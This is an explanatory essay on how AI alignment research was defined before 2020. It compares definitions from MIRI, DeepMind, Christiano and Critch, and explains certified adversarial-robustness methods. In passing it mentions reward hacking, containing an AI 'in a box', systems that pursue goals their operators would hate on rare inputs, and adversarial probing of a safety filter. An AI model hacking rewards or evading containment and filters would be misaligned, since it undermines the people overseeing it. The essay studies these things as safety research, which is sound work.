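# What counted as AI alignment research in the late 2010s, and how the answer changes measurements of the field

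## The question being measured and the five disputed research areas

AI alignment research is research on getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's earliest organizations, under another name in 2000. For more than a decade afterwards, the field consisted of a small circle of philosophers, mathematicians and bloggers. *Timeline of AI safety* places its move into the mainstream after 2013. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and OpenAI started in 2015. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave machine-learning researchers a list of problems to work on.

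Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns its behaviour from data or trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. People looking back disagree about how much alignment research was machine learning research before GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI made available in June 2020. Some say it was a small part of a field led by theory, and others say it was most of the field.

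David Scott Krueger, an AI professor who has argued about the risks of AI since the early years of deep learning, gives evidence for the smaller role in a 2026 memoir. He contrasts fundamental, conceptual problems with what he calls "pragmatic" safety work, which tries to solve safety problems within current approaches to AI. He remembers pragmatic work gaining ground slowly and steadily for a few years, then surging from 2020 because large language models made the problem obvious and made solving it commercially valuable. He also remembers a phase when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time.

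Krueger was well placed to see this because he had done early work on reward modelling (training a system on a learned estimate of what people want) and helped write a research agenda on it. But he gives no count, and a surge after 2020 is compatible with machine-learning work having made up almost any share of the field before then. If it had already been half of a very small field, the arrival of hundreds of newcomers would have looked the same to him.

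The larger role follows most easily if one accepts the title of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Universities produced far more machine learning research than MIRI and its circle produced of any kind, so anyone who counts even a modest share of it as alignment research will find that machine learning dominates the field. A commenter on another forum post, *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment*, made a related complaint, asking whether the other party had never heard of value learning and the "whole DL safety track" (DL is deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks). The commenter added that MIRI had bet against deep learning and lost.

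Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, falls somewhere in between. His retrospective of the field, *What just happened?*, dates a "partial paradigm shift" towards pragmatic and empirical work to about the time of OpenAI's founding, some five years before the surge Krueger describes. This is evidence against the view that the field was purely theoretical until 2020, but it doesn't show that machine learning made up most of the field, because Ngo doesn't give its share either.

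### The terms

Some of this disagreement comes from words, so it helps to fix them, each with a paper that shows the thing itself.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues, is a good example of alignment research. It describes a game between a person and a robot. Both are scored by the person's preferences, which only the person knows, so the robot does well by learning them from the person's behaviour, and the person does well by teaching the robot. The paper is about doing what someone intends, and hardly anyone would leave it out of the field.

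AI safety is the broader aim of keeping AI systems from causing harm of any size, from a car accident to human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits this broader definition; its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. Some writers use a narrower label for work on the most severe harms. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, confine their history to "AI existential safety", which concerns risks morally at least as bad as human extinction. A history of AI existential safety would cite different papers for the same year than a history of AI safety would.

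Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when TAI might arrive estimated how much computation training it would take, using the human brain as one point of comparison. The term matters for counting because some reviewers ask whether each paper is relevant to TAI or only to the AI systems of its time.

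Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, decisions and reasoning are. Ngo's example, in the opening post of *What just happened?*, is *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define its own notion of truth without contradiction. The paper shows that probabilities get around much of this difficulty. One can assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities, so that the assignment describes itself correctly to within an arbitrarily small margin of error. The paper has no data and no trained system. A logic professor told Ngo that the result belongs in every logic textbook. But an early contributor to agent foundations, replying to the same post, called the area an extremely fun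 field of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to aligning the AIs that companies now build, which would make it doubtful that even the theoretical core of the field counts as alignment research.

ML-based work trains, tests or analyses machine-learning systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated agent and asked which behaviour was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the agent then trained to score well by those predictions. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement for which a scoring rule is hard to write by hand. Christiano also co-wrote the logic paper of 2013, so a count that sorts researchers into theorists and experimenters could put him in either group. People also disagree about whether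 the game between person and robot counts as ML-based, because it is mostly theory, but theory about a kind of machine learning.

Prosaic alignment is Christiano's name for aligning advanced AI built with essentially current machine-learning methods, without "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". According to Ngo, Christiano was arguing both against people who thought useful work had to wait until someone knew what powerful AI would look like and against people who thought AI of the current kind probably could not be aligned. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, is a typical example. It proposes that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that people can judge arguments they could not have constructed. Most of the paper is conceptual. In its main experiment, a weak classifier stands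 in for the human judge and is given only six pixels from an image of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy is 59.4% when the pixels are chosen at random and 88.9% when the debaters choose them.

"Prosaic" describes the kind of AI a researcher hopes to align, while "ML-based" describes what the researcher does. Some of the confusion about the period comes from treating the two terms as the same. An essay about debate with no experiment in it is prosaic alignment, but whether it is also ML-based depends on how one treats theory. A paper on fooling image classifiers is ML-based, though its authors may not have considered advanced AI at all.

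### Five areas on the border

Papers of that last kind are the difficult cases. Five research areas produced many of them between 2016 and 2020, and researchers had reasons to work on each area that were unrelated to TAI.

Researchers in adversarial robustness tried to keep a model's answers correct when someone tampers with its input. The standard demonstration is the adversarial example, often an image changed so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough to change the model's classification. People tamper with inputs for money to get past spam filters and malware detectors, and that problem alone would have kept the research going. The subject also attracted people who only wanted to understand how learning works. The *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* reports research that traced adversarial examples, at least in part, to real statistical patterns that hold up on new data but break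 under tiny changes.

Verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a neural network has a stated property for every input in a given range, whereas testing tries only some inputs. Engineers had long used formal proof on computer chips and aircraft software, and they wanted the same assurance for neural networks when these began to appear in such settings. In a well-known 2017 paper, Guy Katz and colleagues checked networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

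Interpretability researchers tried to find out which parts of an input, or which components inside a model, produced a given output. Doctors would want this information before relying on a model that reads chest X-rays, because the model may have learned to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. Banks that had to explain refused loans also had reason to want it, as did programmers repairing faulty models.

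Fairness researchers usually measured whether a system's decisions or errors fell more heavily on some groups than on others, and tried to correct any disparity by changing the data or the training. Much of the area's public prominence came from ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Other cases came from discrimination law, hiring and lending, and all of them concerned systems already in use.

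Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Researchers wanted the system to learn without making disastrous mistakes. The *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* notes that this requires either a formal specification of what counts as a mistake or an overseer who steps in before the system makes one. A solution would also be useful to anyone training a robot arm that is expensive to replace.

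But the same areas also appear in documents written for the alignment field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists safe exploration among its problems, and the review just cited discusses robustness. So readers can't tell from a paper's topic which community it came from. Motive is even harder to use as a test, because authors don't always state their motives. Ngo recalls that when he arrived at DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met considered the company's own mission of building general AI eccentric. In that climate, someone who studied robustness out of worry about TAI had good reason to write an introduction about self-driving cars instead.

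One can also accept that some work helped alignment without calling it alignment research. A reader of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* took roughly this position. The reader agreed that some mainstream work helps significantly and asked for a model that would separate improvements to the wider area from work on the problem itself.

### What goes above and below the line

The machine-learning share of alignment research depends on which areas count as alignment. Suppose there are ten alignment papers, six of them theory and four ML-based, so the share is 40%. If adversarial robustness also counts and contributes ten papers, all ML-based, both the ML-based count and the total grow by ten, and the share rises to 70%. The five disputed areas consist almost wholly of machine-learning work, so including them raises the share.

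The choice of comparison group can matter just as much. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post with figures from after 2020, accepts an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers and compares it with at least 100,000 people in machine learning, a ratio of about one to 300. It also counts about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team and about 400 in the whole company, or roughly one to 57. Both ratios show how small alignment was within a larger group. They don't measure how much of alignment research was machine learning, though the two questions get mixed up. Krueger's memory of dismissive professors is good evidence that few machine-learning researchers cared about alignment, but much weaker evidence of what work those few did.

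The field's measured makeup also depends on whether one counts dollars or papers. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy's grants in 2017 included $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. If each organisation is treated as a proxy for its method, machine learning was already eight times the size of agent foundations in dollars, three years before GPT-3. The proxy is crude because OpenAI did a great deal of research that nobody would call alignment. A count of papers for the same year could also give a very different ratio.

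The definition of alignment research can also be narrowed. Ngo argues that OpenAI's papers on training language models with human feedback differ little from what a far-sighted person trying to make AI more powerful would have done. A reader who agrees might exclude this whole line of work, including the backflip paper. The ML-based share of the field before GPT-3 would then fall, even with all five disputed areas already excluded.

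People still disagree about what counts as alignment research. A more recent forum post, *PSA*, claims that most people in AI safety do not work on aligning superintelligent AI, and lists the few groups that do, including the theorists at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. One commenter describes the theorists' work as a speculative version of interpretability and asks why they count when people building on current interpretability methods do not.

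## Definitions written between 2014 and 2020, and what each lets in

Whether interpretability or any other borderline area counts as alignment research depends on the definition, and several people in the field wrote definitions at the time. Most of these come from research agendas, whose authors mainly wanted to say what they would work on next. They may have left an area out because they thought it irrelevant or because they expected someone else to handle it, and few of them said which.

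### MIRI's agendas of 2014 and 2016

MIRI published its first technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in December 2014. The agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), opens with the prospect of agents that match human general intelligence and then become superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, meaning smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

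Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, reduce that agenda to three questions. How can people build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it? How can they specify beneficial goals formally? And how can they make sure that the agent helps its programmers improve its design, given that the first version will contain mistakes? (Andrew Critch was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and David Krueger was at Mila and the Université de Montréal.)

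Most of the listed problems fall under the question about reliability. One is logical uncertainty, or how confident to be in a mathematical claim before there has been time to prove it. Another is Vingean reflection, or how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself when it can't predict everything the successor will do. None of the five borderline areas has a heading. Verification comes closest, because a proof is one way to gain trust in a successor, but proving something about an agent that nobody has built is very different from checking an aircraft's collision-avoidance network.

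The agenda also has a section headed "Topics that are Tractable, Uncrowded, and Focused". Someone choosing topics by that standard could leave out adversarial robustness, even while thinking it relevant, because other people had reasons to work on it. So the agenda is better evidence of what MIRI wanted to work on than of what MIRI thought the field included.

MIRI's 2014 agenda is best known by its later title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. That version, by Soares and Fallenstein, kept the main problem groups and renamed the chapter on value learning "Value Specification". MIRI's second agenda, by Taylor and colleagues (2016), was on machine learning. It described eight research areas, some about giving a system the right objective and others about limiting the damage when the objective is slightly wrong. Taylor and colleagues noted that many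 of these areas already interested the larger machine-learning community. Anyone who cites MIRI to support the view that alignment research was pure theory has to explain why they count only the 2014 agenda.

### Accidents, and a map of everything

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is about accidents. Critch and Krueger report that it defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poor design.

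The paper's five problems differ in where the fault lies. If designers write down the wrong objective, the system may cause harmful side effects or engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well through a loophole. If the objective is right but impractical to check often, the problem is scalable oversight. Even with a good objective, learning can go wrong because the system does damage while exploring or because it later meets conditions unlike its training, which researchers call distributional shift.

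"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes safe exploration by name, but its definition of an accident is less help in classifying the other four research areas. A network that misreads a road sign because a vandal put a sticker on it is arguably an example of poor design, though the vandalism itself isn't. A lending model that discriminates without its makers intending it to also fits the words "unintended and harmful", though none of the paper's five problems is about discrimination. The list of problems is probably the safer guide, since those are what the paper asked people to work on. The paper also argues that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, so research needs no connection to TAI to count under its definition.

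The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, drew a still wider boundary in *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). Richard Mallah wrote the document as input for a conference and borrowed heavily from both MIRI agendas and from *Concrete Problems*. He used "AI safety" as shorthand for safety, robustness and beneficence together. He wanted a comprehensive map, so he included ordinary computer security and software testing as well as the ethics of an infinite universe.

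Mallah's map includes four of the five borderline areas. Verification has a whole chapter. Adversarial machine learning comes under security, interpretability under the monitoring of systems, and safe exploration under ways to limit a system's impact. Fairness has no heading, although Mallah asks how to combine the values of many people fairly.

But the map also has a branch called "Value Alignment", which covers machine ethics, value learning and the imitation of people, and includes none of the four areas. Two reviewers can therefore cite the same map and disagree about whether to count those areas, depending on whether they treat the whole map or only that branch as alignment literature.

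The verification chapter also covers very different kinds of work. Mallah begins with autopilot software and with seL4, an operating-system kernel that mathematicians can check against a formal specification. He then turns to neural networks, where proofs about the code aren't enough because the behaviour depends on what the network has learned from data. Later he discusses AI systems that rewrite themselves. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make these harder to verify, since a sufficiently powerful formal system can't straightforwardly be used to prove that another like it is reliable. This is close to MIRI's problem of trusting a successor, so a single rule about "verification" would include or exclude both some agent foundations research and some aerospace engineering.

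### Christiano's test

In April 2018, Christiano proposed a much narrower definition in the post *Clarifying AI Alignment*. He wrote that an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do.

The test applies to a particular system and a particular operator, because a system can be aligned with one person and not with another. The system is aligned if it is trying to do what the operator wants, whether or not it knows enough or is capable enough to succeed.

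In Christiano's example, a system thinks H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. The system counts as aligned because it was aiming at "whatever H wants", even though it was wrong about what that was. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of the phrase. On the *de re* reading, the system would fail because it would have to aim at oranges, the thing H in fact wants. An assistant can also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a bad side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, and still be aligned, so more knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

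*Concrete Problems* gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Under this definition, the robot is aligned but badly informed if it was trying to please its owner and didn't know that she cared about the vase. It isn't aligned if it was pursuing a cleanliness score and would have smashed the vase even if it had known. *Concrete Problems* counts both cases as accidents.

The definition also leaves out containment. Christiano had earlier used Bostrom's term "the control problem", which includes keeping a dangerous AI in a secure box. He switched to "alignment" in 2017 after Rob Bensinger suggested it in an email discussion. Christiano uses "alignment" to mean avoiding the difference in preferences that would make a box necessary.

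Rohin Shah, replying to the post, explained its appeal by comparing two ways to divide the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A definition–optimization split separates defining the desired behaviour from working out how to obtain it. A motivation–competence split separates building a system that is trying to do what people want from making it competent enough to do it. Shah liked the motivation–competence split because he thought it put the urgent difficulty in one place, motivation. A well-motivated system could still make mistakes, but he thought them much less likely to cause human extinction. Under the definition–optimization split, both halves are dangerous, because the definition may be bad (a specification problem) or the system may fail to achieve a good one (a robustness problem).

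Shah's comparison explains why people disagree about whether robustness research counts as alignment, though he wasn't writing about which papers to count. People who divide the problem into definition and optimization see robustness research as half of the job, while those who divide it into motivation and competence can put most of it under competence and leave it to the rest of machine learning.

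### Objections to the test

Wei Dai, another commenter, found Shah's explanation very good but objected that it moved crucial and urgent problems out of "alignment". His examples were helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Both take more than good intentions, so they fall under competence, which suggests that they matter less.

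One passage in the discussion suggested that human values might have adversarial examples, as machine learning models do. An AI that sincerely wanted to improve people's lives could be aligned by Christiano's test and still might come up with moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. He was less optimistic about manipulation, because resisting it probably takes great competence, but he considered it a more distant problem. Dai answered that helping is much harder than realising that one should help. He also asked how a system could tell which actions were high-impact before it knew what people valued.

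Christiano had written that he liked the broader definition less partly because it included problems that seemed much less urgent. He now said that he shouldn't have given that reason, because a definition is a bad way to set priorities. He kept the narrow definition because he thought the problems were different in kind and wanted to be able to discuss them separately.

Christiano and Dai also disagreed about the history of the word "alignment". An article on the wiki Arbital had defined AI alignment as the whole topic of developing advanced AI that produces good outcomes when run. Dai believed MIRI had used the word in this broad sense first, and he was willing to call Christiano's problem "AI motivation". Christiano replied that almost every topic on Arbital's own list fitted his narrower definition, and that "beneficial AI" was already available as a name for the broad one. Another commenter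 later observed that Christiano seemed to have settled on "intent alignment".

If Christiano was right about Arbital's list, the two definitions would cover much the same MIRI work but differ on borderline areas such as robustness. A robust system is more likely to produce good outcomes whatever it is trying to do, so robustness research has a strong case for inclusion under Arbital's definition and a weak one under Christiano's.

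The other objection was that "trying" has no clear meaning for a machine. Christiano himself had called his definition "extremely imprecise", and he warned against assuming that a system tries to do what its makers trained it to do. Evolution optimized people for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say they are motivated to maximize it.

A later reviewer of the post took this further with the example of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from the person's behaviour. If the system makes bad assumptions about human behaviour and infers entirely the wrong goals, one observer can describe it as trying to help but misinformed, and another as optimizing something unrelated to what the person wants. The reviewer argued that whether the system counts as intent-aligned therefore depends partly on how people interpret the algorithm. The reviewer also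 thought intent alignment too weak where it was clear, because a well-intentioned system might still carry out a sophisticated plan that was catastrophic for its user.

The reply was that such a catastrophe was possible in theory but would be surprising, and that nobody had shown it to be more likely than an AI pursuing something people don't want. This is a reasonable defence of Christiano's research priorities, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to count a paper on inverse reinforcement learning.

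### DeepMind's two boundaries

A DeepMind safety blog post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, announced on 27 September 2018 (Vika, 2018), divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification concerns whether the system has the right objective, robustness whether it stays safe when conditions change or someone interferes, and assurance whether people can monitor and control it. Nearly all the borderline work could fit these categories. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also used them, in a brief that described AI safety as a search for technical solutions to make AI systems operate safely and reliably. That description would include work on making a present-day medical system safe and reliable.

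Maini also co-wrote DeepMind's main statement on alignment that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The paper addressed how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions" and proposed scaling up reward modelling, the method behind the simulated robot's backflip.

The word "behave" makes the definition in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" broader than Christiano's. According to the paper, an agent's behaviour could remain unaligned even with a correct reward function if the agent had explored too little, its surroundings had changed, or an adversary had crafted its inputs. By Christiano's definition, such an agent could be perfectly aligned but incompetent.

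Several borderline areas therefore become parts of the plan. The agent has to explore safely, which includes learning about unsafe states without visiting them. It might also discover inputs that make the reward model give too much reward, so adversarial robustness matters too. Leike and colleagues list five ways to establish trust in a finished agent, including interpretability and formal verification. They caution that if a separate model has learned the specification, a proof that the agent meets it is only as useful as the specification is accurate.

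However, they don't claim all of these areas. Their closing remarks compare alignment research with work on the robustness of computer vision, as two examples of addressing a problem early. The comparison makes sense only if vision robustness isn't part of alignment. A paper on fooling a reward model would then count as alignment research, while one on fooling a photo classifier probably wouldn't, even if both used the same technique.

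Leike and colleagues also limited themselves to one agent and one user, setting aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade off the preferences of different users. That leaves little room for research on fairness between groups, though they didn't mention such research when they set this limit.

Their view of MIRI's work shows that theory could be borderline as well. They thought the tools of the 2014 agenda might be needed to verify agents that design upgraded versions of themselves, but for now they regarded its answers as intuition pumps for practical questions, not as solutions. They viewed the 2016 agenda more favorably, especially "informed oversight", which they described as building systems that help explain outcomes, a goal close to that of interpretability.

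### Critch's separation of alignment from existential safety

In 2020, Critch devoted much of a long post to distinguishing "alignment", "safety" and "existential safety". He complained that several blogs, including LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, treated them as near-synonyms. He kept "AI safety" as the broad term and reserved "existential safety" for threats on the scale of human extinction. He used "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants.

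Intent alignment concerns what a system tries to do, as distinct from impact alignment, which concerns whether it succeeds. Critch placed Christiano's post under intent alignment and MIRI's 2014 agenda under impact alignment, with the possible exception of the agenda's section on Vingean reflection. In *ARCHES*, he and Krueger had credited the 2014 agenda with introducing the concept of alignment, but he later traced it to a 2002 conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter that, as far as he knew, had nothing to do with existential safety.

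Once the terms are separate, an area can help humanity survive without being alignment research. Critch and Krueger give fairness as an example. People often don't consider it a safety problem, because an unfair system may not threaten anyone's life or property, but it could become a matter of existential safety if AI systems gained global influence. Critch also argued that work on fairness and interpretability strengthens the case for governing AI at all, because companies find it harder to dismiss a proposed rule as impossible to follow once researchers have published ways to follow it.

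Research can also count as alignment without helping existential safety. Critch thought progress in alignment was generally unhelpful because it would speed up the deployment of powerful systems and leave less time for treaties. He made a similar complaint about research that helps systems cope with unfamiliar conditions, and then scored ten research areas on how much they helped existential safety.

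*ARCHES* also has a rule that doesn't depend on knowing researchers' motives. Critch and Krueger chose 29 research directions for their potential to improve existential safety, while acknowledging that people would pursue many of them for unrelated reasons. The list includes transparency and formal verification of machine-learning systems. Under this rule, a verification paper counts whether its author was worried about extinction or aeroplane safety.

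### The five areas under each definition

In the table, "stated" means the authors listed the area or argued for it. "Inferred" means the verdict is based on the wording of the definition or on something the authors said about a related matter. Eleven of the forty verdicts are stated. None of the eleven is for Christiano's definition, because his post doesn't discuss the five areas. The verdicts for *Concrete Problems* are based on its list of five problems, and those for the Future of Life Institute are based on its whole map.

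Only two of the definitions clearly include adversarial robustness, and both define safety rather than alignment. The definition of existential safety is the only one that includes fairness.

| Definition | Adversarial robustness | Verification | Interpretability | Fairness | Safe exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Out (inferred): not a listed problem | Unclear (inferred): proofs about successors, not current networks | Out (inferred): not a listed problem | Out (inferred): nothing on conflicts between people | Out (inferred): not a listed problem |
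| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Unclear (inferred): overlaps with distributional shift but involves an attacker | Out (inferred): a way of checking, not one of the five problems | Out (inferred): not one of the five problems | Out (inferred): not one of the five problems | In (stated): one of the five problems |
| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | In (stated): listed under security | In (stated): has its own chapter | In (stated): listed under monitoring | Unclear (inferred): no heading, but combining people's values is close | In (stated): listed under limiting impact |
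| Christiano, 2018 | Out (inferred): resisting tampering is mostly an ability | Unclear (inferred): depends on whether the proof concerns motives | Unclear (inferred): in if it reveals what the system is trying to do | Out (inferred): an aligned system could carry out an unfair wish | Out (inferred): avoiding mistakes while learning is competence |
| Ortega and Maini, 2018 | In (inferred): tampering is a robustness problem | In (inferred): proofs support robustness or assurance | In (inferred): helps people monitor the system | Unclear (inferred): depends on whether the objective includes it | In (inferred): keeps the system safe in unfamiliar conditions |
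| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Unclear (inferred): in for reward models, apparently separate for vision | In (stated): a way to establish trust | In (stated): a way to establish trust | Out (inferred): only one user | In (stated): needed to avoid unacceptable outcomes |
| Critch, 2020: alignment | Unclear (inferred): in if the system must succeed, not just try | Unclear (inferred): depends on the property proved | Unclear (inferred): a tool that may or may not serve alignment | Out (inferred): he treats it as a demand of governance | Unclear (inferred): in if the system must succeed, not just try |
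| Critch, 2020: existential safety | Unclear (inferred): he doubted the value of a related kind of robustness | In (stated): a research direction in *ARCHES* | In (stated): supports the governance of AI | In (stated): supports the governance of AI | Unclear (inferred): depends on whether the method works for powerful systems |

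## Arguments over adversarial robustness and verification

A classifier f is robust at an input x if it gives the same output for every input x′ within a distance ε of x. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The strength of this claim depends on ε and on the distance measure. Under the ℓ∞ distance, an attacker may alter every pixel of an image, but none by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance, ε limits the total size of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many.

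A classifier can meet the definition of robustness without being correct. One that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, so researchers usually report how many test images a model classifies both correctly and robustly.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding the most damaging x′ exactly is NP-hard for most practical networks. In practice, an exact search takes too long on all but small networks, so researchers bound the worst-case error from both sides. An attack that fools a model on 10% of test images shows that its worst-case error is at least 10%. A certificate, which is a proof about the model, sets an upper limit on its error under any permitted attack.

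### What the certificates prove

Before 2018, researchers typically trained a network to resist known attacks and tested it only against such attacks, and others then invented better ones. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, recall that other researchers broke many of the defences submitted to one leading conference before its review period ended. Wong and Kolter wanted a guarantee that would also hold against attacks nobody had invented yet.

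Wong and Kolter's method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The scores that such a network can produce for an image and all its permitted alterations form a set too irregular to search. Wong and Kolter enclose this set in a larger, simpler one by working out the lowest and highest input that each unit could receive. If both limits have the same sign, the unit acts as a straight line and the enclosure is exact for that unit. If the limits lie on either side of zero, they replace the unit's bent line with the triangle around it. For a unit whose input lies between −1 and 1, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows anything from 0 to 0.5. If the correct class still has the highest score everywhere in the enlarged set, no permitted alteration can make the network misclassify the image.

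Searching the enlarged set means solving a linear program, which would take too long to do for every image. But any valid solution to a related problem, the program's dual, gives a safe bound, and Wong and Kolter compute such a bound with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. They can then train the network to make the bound small.

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1, so each pixel could change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. An ordinary network misread 1.07% of the unaltered digits and 81.68% under a strong attack. The network trained on the bound misread 1.80% of the unaltered digits and 4.11% under the same attack, and the proof shows that no attack within the limit can raise its error above 5.82%.

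Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, worked on the same problem at the same time, for networks with a single hidden layer. Several earlier defences had made a network's scores change slowly at each training image, but the scores could still change steeply nearby, where a stronger attack could find errors. Their method instead bounds how steeply the scores can change anywhere in the permitted region. Their MNIST network misread 4.2% of unaltered digits. At ε = 0.1, its certificate guaranteed an error rate of at most 35%, while the strong attack raised the error rate to only about 15%.

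They also compared the two methods on networks of the same size. Each method's upper bound on error under attack was useful for the network trained with that method and almost useless for the other. Their bounds were 35% and 93%, and Wong and Kolter's were 26% and 99%. Both networks resisted attack fairly well, so a missing certificate is weak evidence that a network is fragile. Later in 2018, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a tighter bound that gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

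None of this worked at the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reached that scale without analysing the network. Its method turns any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

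Let pA be the probability that f gives its most common answer under the noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g's answer stays the same within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "tabby cat" and the other 10% "lynx". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker limited to a change of that size could alter one pixel by about 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or a hundred pixels by about 16 levels each, and g would still label the image "tabby cat".

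Cohen and colleagues prove this by considering the worst possible f that answers "tabby cat" 90% of the time. When the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to that movement, and its probability of answering "tabby cat" falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). At a distance of 0.3 this is still about 75%. At 0.64 it is 50%, and beyond that "lynx" can become the more likely answer. The proof uses no other facts about f, so f can be a network of any size. They also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the probabilities alone.

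These certificates hold only with high probability, because pA has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and accepted a 0.1% chance that any given certificate was wrong. They certified correct answers for 49% of test photographs at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3.

All of these papers study adversarial robustness using verification methods, so counting the two areas separately and adding the totals counts them twice. Verification also includes exact methods, which determine whether an adversarial example exists instead of giving a safe bound. According to Cohen and colleagues, nobody had shown that such methods worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Verification also covers proofs of properties quite different from robustness, such as those that Katz and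 colleagues checked in the aircraft collision-avoidance network.

### Rare catastrophes and exploitable overseers

Christiano's April 2018 definition of alignment mostly leaves out robustness. But in the same year he argued that alignment would need ways to control an AI system's worst-case behaviour, and he discussed adversarial training, verification and transparency as possible methods. A system might behave well on every input its makers try but do something disastrous on another, and good average behaviour wouldn't make up for a failure that can't be undone.

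Christiano's research plan therefore includes techniques that his definition seems to exclude. One can reconcile the plan with the definition by asking why a system fails on a rare input. Misreading a picture is incompetence, but if the input causes the system to pursue something its operator would hate, it is no longer trying to do what the operator wants, so searching for such inputs is a way to look for misalignment.

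*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post by a researcher whom Christiano mentored at OpenAI, uses Christiano's idea of "acceptable" behaviour. A system can make many ordinary mistakes and still behave acceptably, but if it always behaves acceptably and also does well on average, its makers can be content. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing alignment into two problems, overseeing a system well enough to train it and avoiding catastrophes. On this division, worst-case research is about half of the subject.

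Ziegler and colleagues tried out the idea in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to filter the output of a system that continues stories, aiming to block every continuation in which someone gets hurt. People, helped by a software tool, searched for injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers trained the filter on what they found. The experiment borrowed the search for worst cases from robustness research, but it did not limit the adversaries to small perturbations of size ε, since they did not have to stay close to an existing text.

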